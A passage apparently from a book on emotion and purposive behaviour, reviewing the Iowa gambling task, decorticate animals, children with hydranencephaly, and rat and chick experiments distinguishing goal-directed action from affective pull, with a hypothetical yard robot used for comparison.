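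Like ALEC's values, somatic markers indicate how good an option is in the long run, but not why. But a marker can attach to an outcome that the person has in mind, whereas ALEC's values attach only to a behaviour in the robot's present situation. An agent that cannot represent outcomes therefore could not use markers that attach to them.

Damasio and his colleagues tested the hypothesis with a card game, now known as the Iowa gambling task. Players receive a loan of $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing the number of draws in advance. Two decks pay $100 a card, but every ten cards also bring $1,250 in penalties, a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 a card, with only $250 in penalties per ten cards, a net gain of $250. A player who drew only from the high-paying decks would lose $2,500, more than the loan.

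The 44 healthy players gradually came to prefer the good decks and settled on them about halfway through. The six patients with ventromedial damage kept drawing mostly from the bad decks and had to borrow more money. In a further experiment with electrodes on the skin, healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck. The patients showed no such response beforehand, although they responded normally when they lost money. They evidently still reacted emotionally to losses, but not to the prospect of them.

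### What the card game shows

Damasio's group also reported that healthy players began to favor the good decks before they knew which ones were good, as if an unconscious bodily signal were guiding them. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the group's questions had been too general to reveal what players knew. After 20 cards and then after every ten, they asked 20 players to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the one they would choose if they had to keep to a single deck. Each time, most players could identify one of the decks that had served them best so far, and they identified these decks more reliably than they chose them. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain their good choices without an unconscious signal.

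Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that the hypothesis does not require players to be ignorant. Several patients had worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them, as one would expect if they had the knowledge but lacked the emotional signal.

Maia and McClelland (2005) suggested a different explanation, that patients with ventromedial damage do badly because they often find reversals hard. The high-paying decks look better at first because the heavy penalties come later, so players have to reverse an early preference. In *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making Following Ventromedial and Dorsolateral Frontal Lobe Damage*, Fellows and Farah (2005) shuffled the cards to remove this early advantage, and the ventromedial patients did about as well as healthy players. Shuffling should not have removed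 the deficit if missing markers were its cause. Maia and McClelland argued that none of the evidence required the hypothesis, though they did not claim to have disproved it.

They explain the patients' difficulty more as a failure to revise a learned value than as the absence of a bodily warning signal. Later measurements of sweating have not supported Damasio's account. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes an experiment by Fernie and Tunney in which people played well even though their sweating before each draw did not differ between good and bad decks.

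Elliot's life after the operation is striking whatever the card game shows, but he is not a clear case of cognition without emotion. Schneider and Koenigs report that people with similar damage also have trouble imagining the future, and that in one study they had normal emotional responses when experimenters induced different moods. The damage seems to affect several abilities, some of them cognitive.

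Schneider and Koenigs review a finding that bears directly on goal-directed action. Reber and colleagues let people eat a food until they wanted no more of it, then offered them a choice of foods. Healthy people switched to other foods, but patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing the one they had just eaten. The patients probably knew which food they would get. If so, they could represent the outcome but did not adjust their choice to how much they now wanted it.

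## Animals and children without a working cortex

The patients with ventromedial damage had lost one part of the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Some animals and children have almost no cortex, but they keep the deeper parts of the brain that regulate hunger, defence and arousal. Among mammals, they come closest to an agent with affect and no cognition. They still have some cognition, because the deeper parts also locate objects and learn.

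### What is missing and what remains

The basal ganglia and the thalamus lie beneath the cortex. The basal ganglia help to select actions, and the thalamus relays signals to and from the cortex. The hypothalamus, just below the thalamus, monitors energy, temperature and other homeostatic variables. The brainstem, further down, starts with the midbrain and continues to the spinal cord.

Experimenters have produced *decorticate* rats, cats and dogs by removing the cortex. A *decerebrate* animal has usually lost everything above a cut through the brainstem, though some writers use the two words interchangeably. The nearest human condition is *hydranencephaly*, in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing at birth and fluid fills the space. It occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 births, according to *Unveiling what is absent within*, a case report on anaesthesia. The cause is often a blockage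 before birth in the arteries that supply most of the hemispheres.

The parts of the brain that survive vary from child to child. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* lists the thalamus, basal ganglia, cerebellum and brainstem as usually intact, sometimes with a piece of cortex at the back of the head. According to the anaesthesia report, often only the brainstem and thalamus are left.

| Case | Missing | Usually still present |
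|---|---|---|
| Decorticate animals | cortex | basal ganglia, hypothalamus, brainstem |
| "Thalamic" rats | nearly everything above the thalamus | thalamus, hypothalamus, brainstem |
| Children with hydranencephaly | most of the hemispheres | thalamus, hypothalamus, brainstem, often basal ganglia, sometimes patches of cortex |
| A girl described by the neurologist Gamper in 1926 | everything above the thalamus, and a working thalamus | brainstem |

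### Sham rage

In the late nineteenth century, the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz studied dogs after removing much of their cerebral hemispheres. According to *Cost-benefit analysis*, a review of research on fighting, dogs and cats in this condition were abnormally aggressive, sometimes for no visible reason and sometimes merely because a person had handled them. Walter Cannon, the critic of James's theory of emotion, studied the same behaviour in cats from 1925, first with Sydney Britton and then with Philip Bard. The cats arched their backs, hissed, lashed their tails and struck out with their claws, behaviour that Cannon and Britton called *sham rage*.

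The cats generally did not direct their clawing and biting at whatever had provoked them, and standard accounts describe the rage as having no obvious target.

Cannon's group cut through the brain at different levels to find out which region produced the rage. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands*, a history of brain stimulation, reports that the hypothalamus was especially important. Bard found that the full display survived as long as the rear part of the hypothalamus stayed connected to the brainstem. Cuts behind it left only parts of the display, such as a hiss or a stroke of the paw. Other researchers later set off attacks in birds and cats by electrically stimulating the rear hypothalamus.

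Cannon concluded that the hypothalamus organises emotional behaviour and sends impulses up to the cortex, which restrains them and supplies the conscious experience. On this view, a cat without a cortex shows rage but doesn't feel it, which is why its rage is called "sham".

Whatever the cats felt, their rage was of little use to them. An attack is purposive in the feedback sense if it continues, and corrects its aim, until the threat retreats, but the cats clawed at nothing in particular. Their behavior did show that the hypothalamus and brainstem can produce an elaborate emotional display by themselves, and that something in an intact brain normally stops a gentle touch from triggering it.

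Cats that lose their cortex in infancy do much better. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews experiments in which such cats moved about purposefully, found their way by sight and touch, and learned to use a visual cue to choose the correct arm of a T-shaped maze.

### Rats without a cortex

Rats whose cortex has been removed can look almost normal once they recover from surgery. Merker, relying mainly on work by Ian Whishaw, reports that a casual visitor to an ordinary animal house would not notice them, though an experienced observer could identify them by their posture, movement and appearance. They climb, swim, groom, eat and defend themselves, differing from other rats only in the details. Both sexes can mate successfully with normal partners, although they leave out some parts of the usual sequence and perform others abnormally. Females that lost their cortex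 as newborns care for their pups less well than other mothers, but well enough to raise them to maturity.

Play is the best measured of these behaviours. When young rats wrestle, one often ends up on its back with the other on top, a position called a pin. Panksepp, Normansell and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of neonatal decortication on the social play of juvenile rats*, removed the cortex of newborn rats and later compared their play with that of normal rats. Two decorticate rats playing together pinned each other about half as often as two normal rats did, and each pin was shorter. But when a decorticate rat played with a normal one, the two did not differ in how often they pinned each other. Decorticate rats were also just as likely as normal rats to invite play, and their movements, measured on an electronic platform, did not differ in vigour.

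The decorticate rats pinned less but did not invite play less often, so presumably they still wanted to play as much, and Panksepp and colleagues looked for another explanation. Removing only the parietal cortex, which processes touch, reduced pinning by 65 per cent. Numbing the skin of the back with a local anaesthetic made normal rats pin less and stopped rats without a parietal cortex from pinning altogether. The decorticate rats therefore probably pinned less because they moved differently and felt their partners' touch less well, and their urge to play seems to have been intact.

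Decorticate rats lost the ability to adapt their play. Pellis, Pellis and Bell (2010), in *The Function of Play in the Development of the Social Brain*, attribute the motivation to play, and the basic behaviour, to regions below the cortex. The cortex adjusts play to the rat's age and to the situation. *The modulation of play fighting in rats* reports that decorticate rats do not make the usual changes in how they play as they grow up. According to *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, a 2025 review, rats with almost no neocortex still feed, groom, fight and navigate, but often at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The yard robot would have the same fault if it rolled up to the lamp correctly but with a full battery.

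*Affect before diagnosis* (White, 2026) describes a practical class in which Panksepp had 16 graduate students watch pairs of rats for 30 minutes. One rat in each pair had had its cortex removed at three days old, and the other had undergone a sham operation. When asked which rat had no cortex, 12 students chose the wrong one, generally because the decorticate rat seemed to explore more and take more interest in its surroundings. If all 16 had been guessing, 12 or more would have been wrong only about 4 per cent of the time. White infers that the drive to explore is stronger without the cortex to restrain it.

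That may be so, but a rat needs its cortex for little of what it does in half an hour of free exploration. Similarly, someone who watched the yard robot on an ordinary day would not discover that it cannot find a hidden lamp. The students' mistake illustrates Braitenberg's point that behaviour is a poor guide to what is inside.

### Learning without most of the forebrain

Decorticate animals can also learn. Merker cites tests in which decorticate rats learned as readily as normal ones, and White lists conditioning in decorticate rabbits and dogs. Researchers disagree about how much these animals can learn. According to the 2025 review, regions below the cortex can link a cue to a response, but learning about places and contexts requires the cortex. White, however, cites complex spatial behaviour in decorticate rats.

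In *The thalamic rat* (1974), the psychologist Joseph Huston and the physiologist Alexander Borbély removed rats' basal ganglia as well as the cortex, so the thalamus was about the highest part of the brain left. They rewarded a movement by stimulating the hypothalamus through an electrode, a reward that intact rats will work hard to obtain. The thalamic rats learned to make the movement.

The experiment shows that a mammal can connect its own action with a good result using little more than the thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem, but it doesn't show that the rat foresees the result. The current came immediately after the movement, so a cached value would be enough. The rat would only need to become more inclined to repeat what it had just done, an ability the yard robot lacks.

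### Children with hydranencephaly

Doctors have often classed children with hydranencephaly as being in a vegetative state, awake at times but unaware of anything. In 1999 the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues described four such children they had assessed at home. They judged all four to be conscious by the criteria of an ordinary neurological examination.

Merker, a neuroscientist, then joined an internet group for parents and carers of such children. He read more than 26,000 of its messages and kept about 1,200 that described the children's behaviour. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families, including visits to Disney World, and recorded four hours of video. The children were ten months to five years old.

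The children smiled and laughed when they were pleased, and fussed, cried or arched their backs when they were not. They preferred certain toys, tunes and people. A familiar adult could build up a game that took a child from smiling to giggling to great excitement. Some children took simple initiatives within the limits of severe physical disability, such as kicking at trinkets hanging in a frame to make a noise or using a switch to turn on a favourite toy, and showed pleasure when it worked.

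Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, asked 108 caregivers recruited through the same kind of support group more systematic questions. Between 67 and 95 of them answered each question below.

| The child... | Caregivers answering yes |
|---|---|
| feels pain | 96% |
| smiles | 89% |
| recognises certain voices | 88% |
| can call attention to himself or herself | 67% |
| expects certain events | 37% |
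| shows signs of wanting more during play | 34% |
| operates switches on purpose | 31% |
| can make choices | 27% |
| reaches for objects without being offered them | 22% |
| has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt | 9% |

Nearly all the children reacted emotionally, but far fewer did anything that looked like choosing or expecting. Aleman and Merker call the evidence for initiative equivocal. They treated an answer as typical of the condition when the shares of "yes" and "no" answers differed by at least 50 percentage points. By that rule, a typical child does not reach for objects spontaneously, answer yes or no, or take turns in play.

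Disability explains some of this. Many of the children have severe cerebral palsy and poor sight, so a child who wanted a toy might be unable to see it or reach for it. The voice is less affected, and caregivers mostly mentioned sounds when they explained how a child called for attention. One wrote that if the family is in the next room, "he will squeal till we come and talk to him". If this is accurate, his squealing is purposive in a simple sense, because it continues until a particular thing happens. He might squeal because he expects them to come, or he might squeal only because being alone is unpleasant, and stop when the unpleasantness does.

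### How far to trust the observations

Families who belong to a support group are not a random sample. According to the anaesthesia report, most babies with hydranencephaly die within weeks or months, and parents whose babies die that early have less reason to join. Aleman and Merker dispute that prognosis using records of 357 people, the oldest in her thirties, but those records also came from the support group. They also mention a woman in an institution whose condition resembled a vegetative state. They suspect that a lack of stimulation can cause such passivity, but she may instead have had worse brain damage.

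Caregivers may also see more in a child's behaviour than is there. Aleman and Merker reply that people determined to exaggerate would have said yes to more of the questions. Yet 87 per cent said that their child never peered round an obstacle to look at something, and 74 per cent said that their child gave no hugs or kisses. This is good reason to think that they reported the child's behaviour honestly, but honest people can still over-interpret a smile. One caregiver described a boy who relaxes, looks round the room and smiles when he gets home, "as if to say he's happy to be home". The quoted phrase is an interpretation of the smile, of the kind that Pfeifer and Scheier warned about.

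Andersson (2020) reports in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?* that critics have suggested the children's behaviour could be no more than sophisticated reflexes. That is plausible for startle, since 74 per cent of the caregivers who answered the question said their child startled easily. It is less plausible for a child who smiles at his mother's voice and goes still when a stranger speaks, because no one is born with a reflex for a particular family. He must have learned to tell the voices apart, although a learned association would be enough to explain his behaviour.

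The remaining patches of cortex are a further difficulty, though Merker argues that they cannot explain much. They usually include some visual cortex but rarely any auditory cortex, so children who depended on them should see better than they hear. In the survey, 93 per cent of caregivers said their child could hear, but only 31 per cent said without qualification that their child could see. The hearing pathways in these children's brainstems are intact, whereas the optic nerve is often damaged.

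This is a strong argument about the senses, but it doesn't settle where the children's emotions and initiatives come from. Merker notes that cortex along the midline, extending into the medial frontal lobes, sometimes survives too, and it could contribute to either. Gamper's patient is important here because a post-mortem found no brain tissue above her thalamus, yet she had smiled in the ordinary human way. Her case makes it very likely that the brainstem can produce a smile, but it is less informative about the children who operate switches.

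### Whether affect arises below the cortex

Jaak Panksepp, who ran the experiments on play, believed that the basic emotions of all mammals come from circuits below the cortex. He identified seven systems and wrote their names in capitals: SEEKING, LUST, CARE, PLAY, FEAR, RAGE and GRIEF/PANIC. In his theory, these systems come before thought, and the cortex only regulates them.

Besides decorticate animals, his main evidence was electrical stimulation of the brain. Merker notes that currents in the hypothalamus and midbrain tend to evoke whole, natural-looking actions, such as exploring or defending, whereas currents higher or lower in the brain more often evoke fragments of actions. Animals will also work to switch the current on at some sites and off at others. This second finding matters more for whether these states are affective in Scheutz and Sloman's sense, because a current that only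 made a rat's legs run would give the rat no reason to seek or avoid it. The stimulation must therefore also have a valence.

Merker went further and proposed that the upper brainstem can support a basic kind of conscious experience by itself, and that the cortex adds richer contents. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms and Panksepp also argued, in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* (2012), that the cortex is not the seat of consciousness. Their evidence included a patient of Damasio's who had lost the whole insula, a part of the cortex that one theory treats as essential to the feeling self. He could still joke about whether his mind belonged to someone else. But they accepted that his case refutes only that theory, since he had the rest of his cortex.

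Merker also argues from patients who had kept some cortex. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper drew on 750 operations for epilepsy, many of which removed large pieces of cortex from people who were awake and talking. Removing the tissue never made the patients lose consciousness. Adults with massive damage to both sides of the cortex, however, usually end up in a vegetative state. Merker argues that this happens because their brainstem has come to rely on input from the cortex, unlike the brainstem of a child who never had one.

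LeDoux distinguishes two things that are both called "fear". Circuits below the cortex detect a threat and produce freezing, flight and a racing heart. The conscious feeling of fear, in his view, arises when cortical networks represent that one is in danger. A decorticate cat would have the bodily and behavioral responses without the feeling, much as Cannon thought. Barrett argues that no single action amounts to fear, since an animal in danger may freeze, run or attack, and that a circuit for freezing is therefore not a circuit for fear. She thinks that people and animals have simpler feelings of pleasantness and arousal, and that a brain makes emotions such as fear out of them by using concepts learned from experience.

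LeDoux disputes whether an animal without a cortex feels anything, and Barrett disputes what we should call its state. Neither reply denies that the animal can defend itself, feed or play, so the evidence for purposive behaviour does not depend on who is right.

The disagreement continues into 2026. White, a psychiatrist on Panksepp's side, writes that nobody has refuted the core findings in three decades, and describes the cortex as a brake rather than an engine. Much of his evidence is old. For the children he relies on Merker, whose observations Solms also quoted at length in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), so the three do not provide independent support. The 2025 review is more cautious, crediting the regions below the cortex only with "proto-conscious" functions.

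White also cites patients who can say what they feel, but this evidence is mixed. Electrodes deep in the brains of some people with Parkinson's disease have made them laugh, and they reported real amusement. Others cried without feeling sad. People with *pseudobulbar affect*, a condition that can follow a stroke or accompany motor neurone disease, may laugh uncontrollably while they are angry. White concludes that emotion arises below the cortex. But the patients who felt amused had a cortex, and the electrode may have amused them through its effects there, as Cannon's theory would predict. The patients who cried without sadness show how easily a person can express an emotion without feeling it, which makes it harder to infer a child's feelings from her face.

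In *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini accepts that the children are awake and express emotions and preferences, but thinks it is hard to tell whether they feel anything, since they can't report it. He suggests checking whether their sleep has phases like those of dreaming and dreamless sleep. Finding such phases would be some evidence that the children have experiences, though a sleep cycle might also occur without any experience.

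### A midbrain that maps space

Another objection is that these animals and children have cognition, because the midbrain carries out some of it. Stapleton discusses findings of this kind under the heading "Cognition without a cortex".

Merker's own theory supports the objection. He argues that an animal has to settle three questions together: what it needs, what it could do, and where the relevant things are. In his account, all three meet in the roof of the midbrain. The superior colliculus combines sight, hearing and touch into a map of directions around the body. The periaqueductal grey, just beneath it, and the hypothalamus add information about needs and emotions. Signals from the basal ganglia convey which actions are favoured. Suppose a thirsty rat hears water on its left as a shadow approaches from the right. The rat cannot choose to run first and pick a direction later, because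 the result of running depends on the direction. Since needs, actions and directions are brought together in one place, a single competition can decide all of them.

The yard robot has no shared map of this sort, and gets past a plank only by blundering around. A frog hunting an insect steps around a barrier, and Merker reports that a region just in front of its version of the colliculus helps it do this. Before bumping into anything, the frog uses information about where the barrier is in relation to its prey.

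In children without hemispheres, the visual part of the map seems to be very small. *Residual visual function after loss of both cerebral hemispheres in infancy* found that the midbrain can support some vision in the central 5 degrees of the visual field, about the width of three fingers at arm's length, but no useful vision beyond that. One child responded there to a moving face or a striped drum, but not to a moving spot of light.

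The map is also limited in what it represents. In a commentary published with Merker's article, Francisco Aboitiz and two colleagues point out that visual cells in the colliculus mostly respond to something moving, appearing or vanishing, and are rather insensitive to what it is. They think that an animal needs higher regions to pursue goals that are not immediately available. Merker agrees that the map is limited. He calls it a simulation of the world, the body and its needs as they are now, and says that imagining alternative courses of action depends on other parts of the brain.

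Such a map is cognition in Byrne's broad sense but not in Webb's, because it only tracks what is present. The objection also rests on learning. The cats that learned the maze and the children who recognise a voice retain something from past experience, so they are not affect-only agents under any definition of cognition that includes learning.

Aboitiz and colleagues also describe how the midbrain might help an animal learn which of its actions caused an unexpected event. The colliculus can trigger a brief burst of dopamine within about a tenth of a second of the event, which may help the animal connect the event with whatever it was doing just before. Some of that learning would take place in the basal ganglia, which decorticate animals keep.

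Merker describes the behaviour of decorticate mammals as "purposive, goal-directed". "Purposive" is justified for the rats that feed, mate and raise young, but "goal-directed" is justified only in a loose sense, because his evidence doesn't show whether they act to bring about an outcome they represent. The child who presses a switch to start a favourite toy might foresee what the toy will do, or pressing the switch might have become attractive because it has had good results before. To tell which, an observer would have to check whether she still pressed it when she had already had enough of the toy.

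## How experiments tell goal-directed action from affective pull

Psychologists have run similar checks on rats since the early 1980s, using food instead of a toy, to find out whether an animal acts because it expects a certain result or because something in front of it attracts it. The second possibility is *affective pull*, the power of an object or cue to draw an agent closer or drive it away, whatever the movement brings about. The lamp in the yard has this power over the hungry robot.

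### Belief and desire in a rat

The Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson and several colleagues developed the standard tests. He and Cecilia Heyes proposed two conditions for calling behaviour a goal-directed action. *GOALIATH*, which presents a theory of goal-directed behaviour, describes them as a belief criterion and a desire criterion. The agent must show that it knows how the behaviour is related to the outcome and that it wants the outcome.

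*Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* points out that goal-directed action can fail because the agent lacks the causal knowledge, doesn't value the outcome properly, or can't combine the two. The third problem may explain why the patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing a food they had just eaten their fill of.

"Belief" and "desire" sound like a lot to attribute to a rat, and *GOALIATH* suggests that the definition includes some unnecessary theory. In practice, the tests require only that behaviour change in the right way when an experimenter alters either the value of the food or the effect of the action, leaving the other unchanged.

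### Making the food worthless

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and, during the same period, gave them a second kind whether or not they pressed. Then, away from the lever, they devalued one of the foods by making the rats ill after they ate it, which left the rats averse to it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the other food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again but gave them no food.

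The test must leave out the food because, if pressing still produced it, a rat could taste it, find it disgusting and gradually give up, much as a robot with cached values gives up on a dead charging plate. Without food, the rat can't learn this way during the test, and illness has never followed a press. A rat that presses less from the start must therefore be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now nasty.

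The rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the control rats. The control rats had also been ill and come to dislike a food, so general sickness or loss of appetite cannot explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. In a second experiment, Adams and Dickinson alternated the two foods within every session, so the rats had equal reason to associate the chamber with either food. The result was the same, which makes it unlikely that the experimental rats had merely come to dislike the place.

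If the two groups had pressed equally often, the likely explanation would have been a cached value for pressing or a *habit*, in which the sight of the lever prompts the movement directly. Neither includes information about which food pressing brings, so a rat acting this way might refuse the pellets and still press the lever that used to deliver them.

Affective pull could also explain why the rats pressed less. A rat has often seen the lever when food arrived, so if the food becomes nasty, the lever may become less attractive too. The rat would then press it less without knowing what pressing does. An experimenter could rule this out with a single rod that the rat pushes left for one food and right for another. The rat approaches the same rod for both foods, so a change in the rod's attraction could not explain why the rat stopped pushing in only one direction.

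### After long training

Rats that have had much more practice tend to press at the same rate whether or not the food has become worthless, even if they have tasted it since it changed. Dickinson explains this as a shift in control from knowledge of what pressing brings to habit. How readily a habit forms also depends on the food schedule. If one press in ten on average produces a pellet, a rat that presses twice as fast earns twice as much, and its pressing tends to stay sensitive to the food's value. If a pellet instead becomes available about once a minute, pressing faster earns hardly any more, and habits form more readily.

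A rat can therefore stop using what it knows about an outcome while its behaviour at the lever looks the same as before, so only the devaluation test reveals the change.

*Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014) offers a different explanation, called *defocusing*, for some failures of the devaluation test. With long experience, an animal's representation of the outcome may become vaguer, so that it expects something tasty rather than a particular pellet. Similarly, someone who has been ill after eating watermelon might go to the fruit stall expecting only a juicy treat, and discover only at the first bite that watermelon now disgusts her. On this account, the overtrained rat still acts for an outcome, but its idea of the outcome is too vague for the aversion to affect what it does. If this explanation is right, failing the test is weaker evidence against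 goal-directed action than passing it is in favour.

### Food that runs away

The other approach is to change what the action does. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, tested 40 hungry chicks, a few days old, in a straight runway with a familiar food cup. Photocells tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction. The cup moved twice as far as the chick did for 20 chicks, and half as far for the other 20.

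Suppose the cup is 20 centimetres away and moves twice as far as the chick. If the chick walks 5 centimetres towards it, the cup retreats 10 and the gap grows to 25. If the chick walks 5 centimetres away, the cup follows 10 and the gap shrinks to 15. The chick has to walk 20 centimetres away from the cup to reach the food. A chick in the other group can catch the cup by walking forwards, though it has to cover 40 centimetres instead of 20.

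Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup in each trial. For half the chicks in each group only the cup moved, and for the rest the visible surroundings moved with it.

| How far the cup moved | What moved | Successful trials | Successful trials with the motor off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as far as the chick | cup and surroundings | 22% | 97% |
| Twice as far as the chick | cup alone | 35% | 100% |
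| Half as far as the chick | cup and surroundings | 94% | 96% |
| Half as far as the chick | cup alone | 99% | 100% |

The chicks that had to retreat mostly ran after the cup and drove it away, some running so fast that they slipped. The other chicks coped well with a moving cup, so movement alone was not the difficulty. On the last day Hershberger switched the motor off, and nearly every trial succeeded, which shows that the chicks that had failed earlier were still hungry and able to walk to food.

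A chick that wanted the food and knew that retreating brought it would have retreated. Even without that knowledge, cached values could have made a chick retreat once retreating had brought food a few times. Instead, the sight of the cup drew the chicks forwards even though this lost them the food, so their approach was largely insensitive to its consequences.

Hershberger explained this by feedback. In his view, a chick moves so as to make the cup look larger, which normally brings it closer. His apparatus reversed the effect of each step, so every attempt to reduce the distance increased it. The chick's approach is normally purposive in the feedback sense, but the feedback loop has no mechanism for detecting that its corrections now go the wrong way. The yard robot would fail in the same way if its lamp moved away twice as fast as the robot advanced.

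One chick complicates this picture, because it failed on only six of its last 60 trials even though its surroundings moved twice as far as it did. It faced the side wall and stepped sideways until a piece of glittering tape above the cup was directly in front of it, then put its head down to eat. If it lowered its head too early, it saw the cup and chased it away, as the other chicks did.

Among the chicks for which only the cup moved, many at first learned to walk to a piece of tape on the wall that marked where they would meet the cup. Later they began to turn towards the cup too soon, and their success declined. These chicks had evidently learned something useful about where to go, and the sight of the food overrode it. The experiment shows how strong affective pull can be, but not that chicks can never learn what their movements bring about. The chicks were also only two weeks old at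 the end and had spent most of their lives in small cages, so the result may not hold for adult hens.

### Tasting before valuing

In the devaluation test, illness changed the value of the food. Reducing hunger seems a more direct way to lower that value, but a rat's actions do not always reflect the change. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues, in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets, made them less hungry, and tested them without delivering any food. The rats pressed as much as before unless they had previously eaten those pellets when they were not short of food.

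Bernard Balleine and Dickinson call this *incentive learning*. An animal has to learn what a food is worth in a given state by eating it in that state. The woman who knows there are biscuits in the tin but stays in her chair after a large dinner may be able to do so only because she has eaten biscuits on a full stomach before. Adams and Dickinson's rats had a similar chance to learn, because their aversion developed over several pairings of the food with illness and they could taste the food again after the first pairing.

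Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, conclude that hunger and thirst influence goal-directed actions in two ways. The first depends on cues the animal associates with the food, which can directly prompt it to act. The second depends on the value the animal has learned to give the outcome, which a change in hunger alone cannot alter.

It seems an awkward arrangement, since the rat's body already has a measure of how much energy it needs. Dickinson and Balleine propose that the systems that track bodily needs cannot pass this information straight to the system that represents actions and outcomes. Feeling connects the two, in several steps:

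1. A need changes the animal's reaction to a food, so that the same pellet is delicious to a hungry rat and dull to a full one.
2. The animal eats the food and feels pleasure, indifference or disgust.
3. It attaches this reaction to its representation of the food, as the value the food has in that state.
4. When it is in that state again, it uses the value to decide whether an action that brings the food is worth performing.

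If this is right, affect and cognition each supply something the other lacks. The yard robot's pleasure keeps it on the plate, but the robot has no representation of charging to attach a value to. A machine with a perfect map of the yard but no such pleasure could work out how to reach every plate, but would have no value to guide its choice.

The experiments give stronger evidence that rats need to taste the food than that they need to feel anything. A signal from the tongue could change the food's stored value without any conscious pleasure, and the rats would press the lever in the same way. Some researchers define pleasure broadly enough to include such unfelt reactions. Under that definition, Dickinson and Balleine's proposal would describe a connection that an engineer could build into a machine, whether or not the machine felt anything.

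### A disgusting taste that became attractive

Affective pull can adjust to a new need without further tasting. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, showed this with a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater. They squirted it into rats' mouths through a tube, because rats will not normally drink it. Just before each squirt, a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound. A lever on the opposite wall signaled sugar water, and a third signaled nothing.

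The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed.

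The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most of them also licked their lips or paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant. They did all this even though they had only ever found the salt solution disgusting. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third lever. Once their salt levels returned to normal, they were no longer drawn to the salt lever and partly went back to avoiding it.

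A cached value cannot explain this, because every experience that contributed to it had been bad. Robinson and Berridge use a model in which the body's present state modifies the value that a cue has acquired. Leaving aside rewards expected later, the model gives

present value = learned value + log κ,

where κ stands for the effect of the present state. Suppose that the salt lever has a learned value of −2. In the state in which the rat was trained, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the value stays at −2. If the need for salt raises κ to 20, the natural logarithm is about 3 and the value becomes 1. Multiplying the learned value by 20 would instead have made it −40, and the rat would have fled faster.

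The sum alone does not explain why only one lever became attractive. If the need for salt added 3 to every cue, the third lever would have gone from 0 to 3. Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats must have had information about what each lever predicted (here, saltiness), separately from how unpleasant it had been. They call this process *model-based*, meaning that it uses a representation of what leads to what, whereas cached values are *model-free*.

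The representation may be very simple. Dayan and Berridge discuss a possibility that goes back to Ivan Pavlov, who studied how animals learn that one event signals another. In this account, the cue comes to activate some of the brain regions that respond to what it signals. Seeing the lever would then partly activate the rat's response to saltiness, and the rat's current need would determine whether that response was attraction or disgust. Braitenberg's *mnemotrix* wire could do something similar. If a vehicle that had learned to avoid humming lamps became cold, and a switch reversed its response to heat, the hum would attract it the first time it heard it again.

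The rats were still not performing a goal-directed action. The lever wasn't salty, and touching it had never produced salt. During training the solution had arrived whatever they did, so they knew of no action that would produce it. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably have kept responding to the levers during training even if doing so had lost them sugar or brought them more salt. That would make them much like the chicks that chased their food away.

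In the wild, an animal that approaches a cue for salt will often find some. Robinson and Berridge mention elephants in Kenya that have chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later reportedly follow the smell of the volcano's smoke back to the mountain. An elephant could make this journey without representing that walking there would bring it salt, if a lack of salt made the smell itself attractive.

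Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats newly in need of salt did not choose actions that would have obtained it until they had tasted salt in that state, as incentive learning predicts. In some other experiments, rats short of salt pressed a lever more if it had previously delivered salt. But the lever was also a cue for salt, so the rats may have pressed it because it attracted them. The two sets of findings are compatible if the same rat has one system that immediately makes a salt cue attractive and another that still uses salt's old, low value.

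That division may not be complete, since Dayan and Berridge say only that actions *may* require a new tasting. Most of Robinson and Berridge's rats also showed the facial reactions of pleasure before they tasted any salt. If such reactions inform the planning system of a food's new value, the cue alone might have informed it without a taste. The researchers did not test whether these rats would then choose an action they had learned would bring salt.

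Affective pull is not always so flexible. Dayan and Berridge describe a study by Peter Holland in which rats learned, after long training, that a food was bad. A cue for that food still made them work harder at the lever that used to deliver it, although they put their heads into the food dish less often. The speed at which behaviour adapts to a new value therefore can't identify goal-directed action on its own. The experimenter must also test whether the behaviour depends on what it brings about.

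### Acting in anger for no further end

People also do things out of emotion that do not seem to serve a purpose. Someone hits her thumb with a hammer and hurls the hammer across the room. A father ruffles his child's hair in a burst of joy. In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse called such actions *arational*. The person acts intentionally, unlike someone who startles, but would not have acted without the emotion and does not act in order to achieve anything.

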